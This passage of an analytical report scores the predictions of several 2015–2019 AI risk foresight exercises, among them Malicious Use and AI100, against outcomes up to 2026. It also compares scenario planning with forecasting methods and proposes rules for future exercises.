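One explanation is that the exercises overlooked harm from the ordinary use of a popular product, with no attacker and no malfunction. This explanation fits emotional dependence well and invented facts fairly well. It fits data centres less well, because they harm neighbours and bill-payers who may never use the product. It does not fit sexual deepfakes, where the user is the attacker.

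The Arizona contributors had also imagined a harm of this kind in their AI-consult story, but in that story patients first use the system in a doctor's office, and insurers and the government back it. The contributors did not imagine a teenager talking to a general-purpose chatbot alone at night.

A better explanation is that, in the exercises, large-scale harm was expected to come from some central actor, such as a criminal who automates phishing, a government that watches its citizens or an insurer that adopts a new system. In all five of the harms they missed or nearly missed, the scale comes from many people making separate decisions, such as a student who makes a fake picture of a classmate or a lawyer who fails to check a citation. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for two minutes. That is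 too little for anyone to list as a threat, and even a billion such queries a day would need only about 14 megawatts on average. The strain on the grid comes from the combined demand of many companies, once longer tasks, pictures, video and the training of new models are included.

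## What the record says about each method

The verdicts in the earlier sections show that participants were much better at predicting what AI would be able to do than what effects it would have. The method they used (panel, workshop or story writing) seems to have mattered less, though seven exercises are too few to be sure.

### The combined tally

The verdict tables cover 65 claims from five of the seven exercises and leave out the claims by RAND and Forrester. The survey and the State of AI forecasts have separate scores.

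| Type of claim | Claims | Happened | Happened in part | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 19 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Use | 24 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Scale | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Consequence | 17 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Total | 65 | 18 | 19 | 28 |

Almost half of the capability claims have fully come true, but only two of the 17 consequence claims have. Both were reassurances from the AI100 panel, which said that AI was not an imminent threat to humankind and that it would replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term. None of the harmful consequences the exercises described has fully happened.

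Timing explains part of this gap. Eleven of the 13 open consequence claims are not due until 2030 or later, and the other two have no date. Consequences also come after the capabilities that cause them. But the Arizona handout has a similar gap, even though most of its claims of each type have distant dates. Four of its seven capability claims have come true at least in part, compared with one of its ten consequence claims.

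Chance is a less likely explanation. If the 11 full hits had been distributed at random among the capability and consequence claims, nine or more would have been capability claims only about one time in 40. That figure is accurate only if the claims are independent, which they are not, and a single marker judged all of them.

### The 19 attacks in *Malicious Use*

Brundage and colleagues named 19 types of attack, so their report is the easiest of the scenario documents to score as a whole. The table below gives each attack one mark, for the type of claim that best fits its description. Only the capability claims had a deadline of February 2023. "Not yet" means a claim without a deadline had no clear public case by then.

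The last column marks two weaknesses. A claim is "already true" if it had come true before the report appeared. It is "vague" if it badly fails forecasters' clairvoyance test. A claim passes that test if someone who could see the future could tell whether it came true without asking what it meant.

| Domain | Attack | Type | February 2023 | December 2026 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Automated social engineering | Capability | Happened | Happened | |
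| Digital | Automated discovery of software flaws | Capability | In part | Happened | |
| Digital | More sophisticated automated hacking | Capability | Did not happen | Happened | Vague |
| Digital | Human-like bots overwhelm a service | Use | Not yet | Still open | |
| Digital | Criminals automate routine tasks | Use | Not yet | In part | |
| Digital | Machine learning picks victims | Use | Not yet | Still open | |
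| Digital | Poisoning of consumer models | Use | In part | In part | |
| Digital | Copying of private models | Use | Not yet | In part | |
| Physical | Terrorists repurpose commercial systems | Use | Happened | Happened | Already true |
| Physical | Unskilled people gain high-skill attacks | Capability | Did not happen | In part | Vague |
| Physical | One person attacks with many drones | Use | Not yet | Still open | |
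| Physical | Swarms attack at machine speed | Capability | In part | In part | |
| Physical | Attacks further removed in time and space | Capability | In part | Happened | |
| Political | States use automated surveillance against dissent | Use | Happened | Happened | Already true |
| Political | Realistic fake video and audio | Capability | In part | Happened | |
| Political | Personalised disinformation | Use | Not yet | Still open | |
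| Political | AI finds influential people to approach | Use | Not yet | In part | |
| Political | Floods of noise hide real information | Consequence | Not yet | Still open | Vague |
| Political | Platforms steer users through their feeds | Use | Happened | Happened | Vague; already true |

The total is four full hits and five partial hits as of February 2023, and eight full and six partial as of December 2026. The percentages below count every open claim as a failure, so they are the lowest possible given these verdicts.

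| Claims counted | Number | Feb 2023, full hits only | Feb 2023, partials as hits | Dec 2026, full hits only | Dec 2026, half credit | Dec 2026, partials as hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 21% | 47% | 42% | 58% | 74% |
| Without vague claims | 15 | 20% | 53% | 40% | 57% | 73% |
| Without claims already true | 16 | 6% | 38% | 31% | 50% | 69% |
| Without either | 13 | 8% | 46% | 31% | 50% | 69% |

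Excluding vague claims barely changes the score, because they did about as well as the rest. The way partial hits are counted matters most. It changes the 2026 score for all 19 claims by 32 percentage points, so any single hit rate quoted for this report mostly reflects that choice. Excluding claims that were already true also matters, especially in 2023. Without them, social engineering was the only full hit at the deadline.

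Individual verdicts can also change the score. Terrorists use commercial drones, but mostly without AI, so a stricter marker would count that prediction as a partial hit. The share of full hits in 2026 would then fall from 42% to 37%.

The 11 use claims are a bigger problem because they have no deadline and so can't be proved wrong. A checker who left the open claims out of the 2026 count and treated partials as hits would give the report a perfect score. The five-year limit is also not firm. When the report came out, the University of Cambridge (2018) quoted Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of its authors, as saying that the report was an attempt to imagine the world in "the next five to ten years", which could extend the limit to February 2028.

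### Comparing the methods

| Method | Exercise | What it can be judged by | Record so far | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | AI100 | Claims about city life by 2030 | 5 of 14 happened, 3 in part | Two of the hits say that something would not happen |
| Adversarial workshop | Arizona | Claims in the handout | 3 of 21 happened, 5 in part | The debate itself has no public record |
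| Expert report | Malicious Use | 19 types of attack | 8 of 19 happened, 6 in part | Uses have no deadline |
| Threat stories | Threatcasting West | Whether the warning signs gave notice | One good sign among the ten checked | Most signs fit almost any future |
| Ranked threats | London | Whether the gravest crimes became common | Slightly better than chance | Delegates ranked concern, not likelihood |
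| Survey | Grace and colleagues | Brier score | Right on pace, weaker on order | Tasks, not harms |
| Dated forecasts | State of AI | Hit rate after a year | 57% with half credit | Few forecasts about harm |

This table is not enough to rank the methods. The AI100 panel had a higher share of full hits than the Arizona workshop, 36% against 14%, but chance could explain the difference. If the eight hits had been spread at random among the two groups' 35 claims, the panel would have got at least the five it did about one time in seven. The groups also had different tasks: the Arizona participants were asked for worst cases, and a panel asked for the same might have done no better.

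The record contains almost no evidence on whether setting a red team against a blue team improves foresight. The Arizona claims were all written before the debate. The debate may have weeded out the weakest claims or made the claims more extreme, but people who didn't attend can't tell which.

Nor can the sample separate method from people, because the exercises shared several participants.

Only the survey and the State of AI forecasts were precise enough to be shown wrong, and both groups learned something specific as a result. The survey's organisers, for example, learned that mathematics came decades earlier than forecast. Brundage and colleagues' claim about bots has not been shown right or wrong in almost nine years, so they can't learn anything comparable from it.

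### Should anyone score a scenario?

Many scenario planners would object to the tally above. They write scenarios to prepare an organisation for several futures, and a scenario can do that even if it never happens. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a way to improve decisions and learning "without trying to predict the future".

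Their best example comes from NASA's Johnson Space Center, which manages American human spaceflight. In 2005 its director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre became an "integrator" that linked NASA with companies and foreign partners. The leaders rejected the scenarios at a retreat in 2006, partly because many of them thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. But the idea persisted, and the centre later formed alliances with industry and created the post of chief technologist.

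This is good evidence that a scenario can be useful after its audience has rejected it. It is weaker evidence against scoring, because the scenario was also a good prediction. SpaceX began flying NASA's astronauts to the space station in 2020. The study is also an insider's account, since one of its two authors had worked at NASA for more than thirty years.

Scenarios do not always lead to preparation, so planners who claim that benefit need evidence that people prepared. Chermack and colleagues also describe a study of 24 large Australian companies that published climate scenarios. Most gave little detail about how the scenarios had affected their strategy, and many seemed to treat them as a formality.

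Forecasting researchers have a more basic objection. Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who ran the winning team in a forecasting tournament for American intelligence agencies, has long argued that vague predictions let experts avoid finding out that they were wrong. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) adds that good stories mislead people about probability. For example, someone may think that a war between the United States and China over a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war between them for any reason, even though the second category includes the first and so must be at least as likely.

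Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true as a whole. If a story has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of the whole story is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The WannaLaugh story has at least five steps, from faster discovery of software flaws to a countermeasure that wrecks millions of devices. Only the first step has happened, so a single grade for the whole story would hide that this step was predicted correctly.

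But the questions in Tetlock's tournament generally looked between a month and a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Scoblic and Tetlock concede that even the best forecasters do little better than chance at three to five years. Most of the exercises looked ten or fifteen years ahead, and nobody has shown that careful probabilities are much better than careless ones at that range. Forecasters can also answer only the questions someone thinks to ask, and a tournament in 2017 would have been very unlikely to include one about teenagers confiding in chatbots.

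Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, question whether planners have to choose between the two approaches. Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining them. Planners would write several scenarios and attach a cluster of short-term questions to each, and the answers would show which future was approaching. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* describes a five-step version of this idea from RAND and the forecasting company Metaculus.

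The fairest way to judge the exercises of 2015–2019 is to score their individual claims but not their stories. As the planners point out, a story is only one possible future. But a plain statement about what criminals will do should be scored even if the planners call it part of a scenario.

### Warnings that prevent harm

A warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. Brundage and colleagues allowed for this by predicting what would happen if nobody developed adequate defences. The condition is reasonable, but it makes their predictions even harder to prove wrong, because good defences could always be the reason a predicted attack never happened.

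The best-documented success is from another field. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the gases. Scientists have since measured a decline in the gases and the first signs of recovery in the ozone layer. Paul Newman and colleagues estimated in 2009 that, without limits, about two-thirds of the layer would have disappeared by 2065. The case is convincing because the chemistry is well understood and researchers could measure every stage between the warning and the result.

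The millennium bug is a harder case. Companies and governments spent heavily to stop computers from misreading the year 2000, and very little went wrong, even in Italy and Russia, where people had prepared much less. Those countries may have benefited from software that others had repaired, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared.

No one seems to have documented a case in which one of the seven AI exercises prevented a harm. The closest case is OpenAI's decision to hold back its text generator GPT-2. A year earlier, a report by Brundage and colleagues had proposed that researchers assess the risks of some work before publishing it. Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei worked on both that report and the GPT-2 announcement, so the report probably influenced the decision. But without strong evidence of misuse, it is unclear whether there was much harm to prevent.

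In July 2024 a caller attempting fraud imitated the voice of Ferrari's chief executive. The manager who took the call asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended to him, and the caller hung up. The precaution clearly worked, but nothing connects it to an exercise.

To show that an exercise prevented a harm, researchers would need evidence that a precaution worked and that the exercise's warning led people to adopt it. In the case of voice-cloning fraud, they could compare companies that check payment requests by calling back on a known number with similar companies that do not. If criminals tried cloned voices equally often on both groups, and the companies that called back lost much less, researchers could credit the precaution. They could also credit the exercise only if records showed that its warning had led companies to start calling back. Without that evidence, a predicted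 harm that did not happen should not count as a success.

### How other forecasts have done

Conservation scientists have carried out the kind of check that the AI exercises lack. In 2009 a group led by William Sutherland listed 15 little-known issues that might affect wildlife, including microplastics and synthetic meat. The idea came from conservationists' earlier failure to discuss the environmental harm from biofuels, which American and European governments had begun promoting.

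*Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) judged each issue on the list by its later coverage in scientific papers and the news. Five had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged. The list therefore scores 33% if only widespread effects count and 73% if moderate ones do too. The figures for *Malicious Use* are 42% and 74%, so both scores depend heavily on whether the middle category counts. The resemblance between the two records is partly a coincidence, since the two groups measured different things, but it suggests that the AI report's record is respectable for a list of emerging threats.

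Organisers tend to judge their own work generously. In *Conservation issues on the horizon*, Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) write that "almost all" of the issues had become more important, although four of the 15 had low effects or had not emerged. They also report that specific issues, such as lionfish invading the Atlantic, have often done better than general ones.

The results of a 2022 tournament are a reason for caution about the claims that are still open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be settled. The 169 participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, the experts had given an average probability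 of 25% to what happened, and the superforecasters 10%. But both groups overestimated climate technology, expecting machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did.

Individual participants also did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change. Those who did well on the short-term questions did not consistently differ from the others in their views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. So the Arizona contributors' success with the friend's email is weak evidence that they are right about the healthcare system of 2050.

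Even when a forecast is full of numbers, its grade can depend heavily on how the results are averaged. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project averaged over categories such as computing power and revenue, and found that progress was running at 65% of the speed AI 2027 had predicted. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives a range of 70–90%, but it drops some of the older predictions, so the rise doesn't reliably show that progress sped up.

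A score can be misleading even when both sides agree on it. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the most important part of the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research, had scored only 17%. The forecasters replied that the score was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point, and that the speed-up was growing at about the rate they had expected.

### Rules for the next exercise

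Each claim should have a date, which the 11 use claims in *Malicious Use* lacked, and a probability, which only the survey stated. Even a rough probability lets the organisers find out later whether their guesses were too high. The claim about human-like bots could become: "By the end of 2031, police or the company affected will report that an attacker used bots imitating people to shut down a service with over a million users for at least a day. Probability: 20%."

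Participants should then give the consequence its own probability. If the Arizona contributors had done this for the collapse of online communication, they might have noticed how many other things had to go wrong first.

At least one session should focus on harms that nobody intends, since even the groups free to consider them missed chatbots that deepen a user's delusions and the strain on power grids. Organisers could ask what would happen if a hundred million people used a product as its maker intended, and who would pay for the electricity.

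The Threatcasting West worksheets did not name anyone responsible for the warning signs. The next group should name an office, say what it will do when a sign appears, and phrase each sign as a question that forecasters can answer in advance. For the story about AI doctors in Nigeria, they could ask whether a national health service in Africa will adopt a diagnostic system by the end of 2028 without publishing a test on local patients. If forecasters raised their estimate from 10% to 30%, the office could act before the system reached any clinics.

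Organisers should publish what participants concluded as well as what they read beforehand. The Arizona workshop would have been far more informative if its organisers had done this. Organisers should also record any precautions people take as a result of an exercise, because without that record nobody can show that the exercise prevented anything.

At the start, the organisers should set a date for the re-check and pay for it. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked experts what research on AI forecasting should tackle, and checking earlier forecasts was among the highest priorities. A re-check need not cost much. The conservation group's annual scan has a budget of £9,000, and because the group ran it every year, somebody was still there to review the earlier results after ten years. The organisers should also fix the marking rules, including the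 credit for partly correct forecasts, before anyone knows the outcomes, and at least one marker should have had no part in the exercise.
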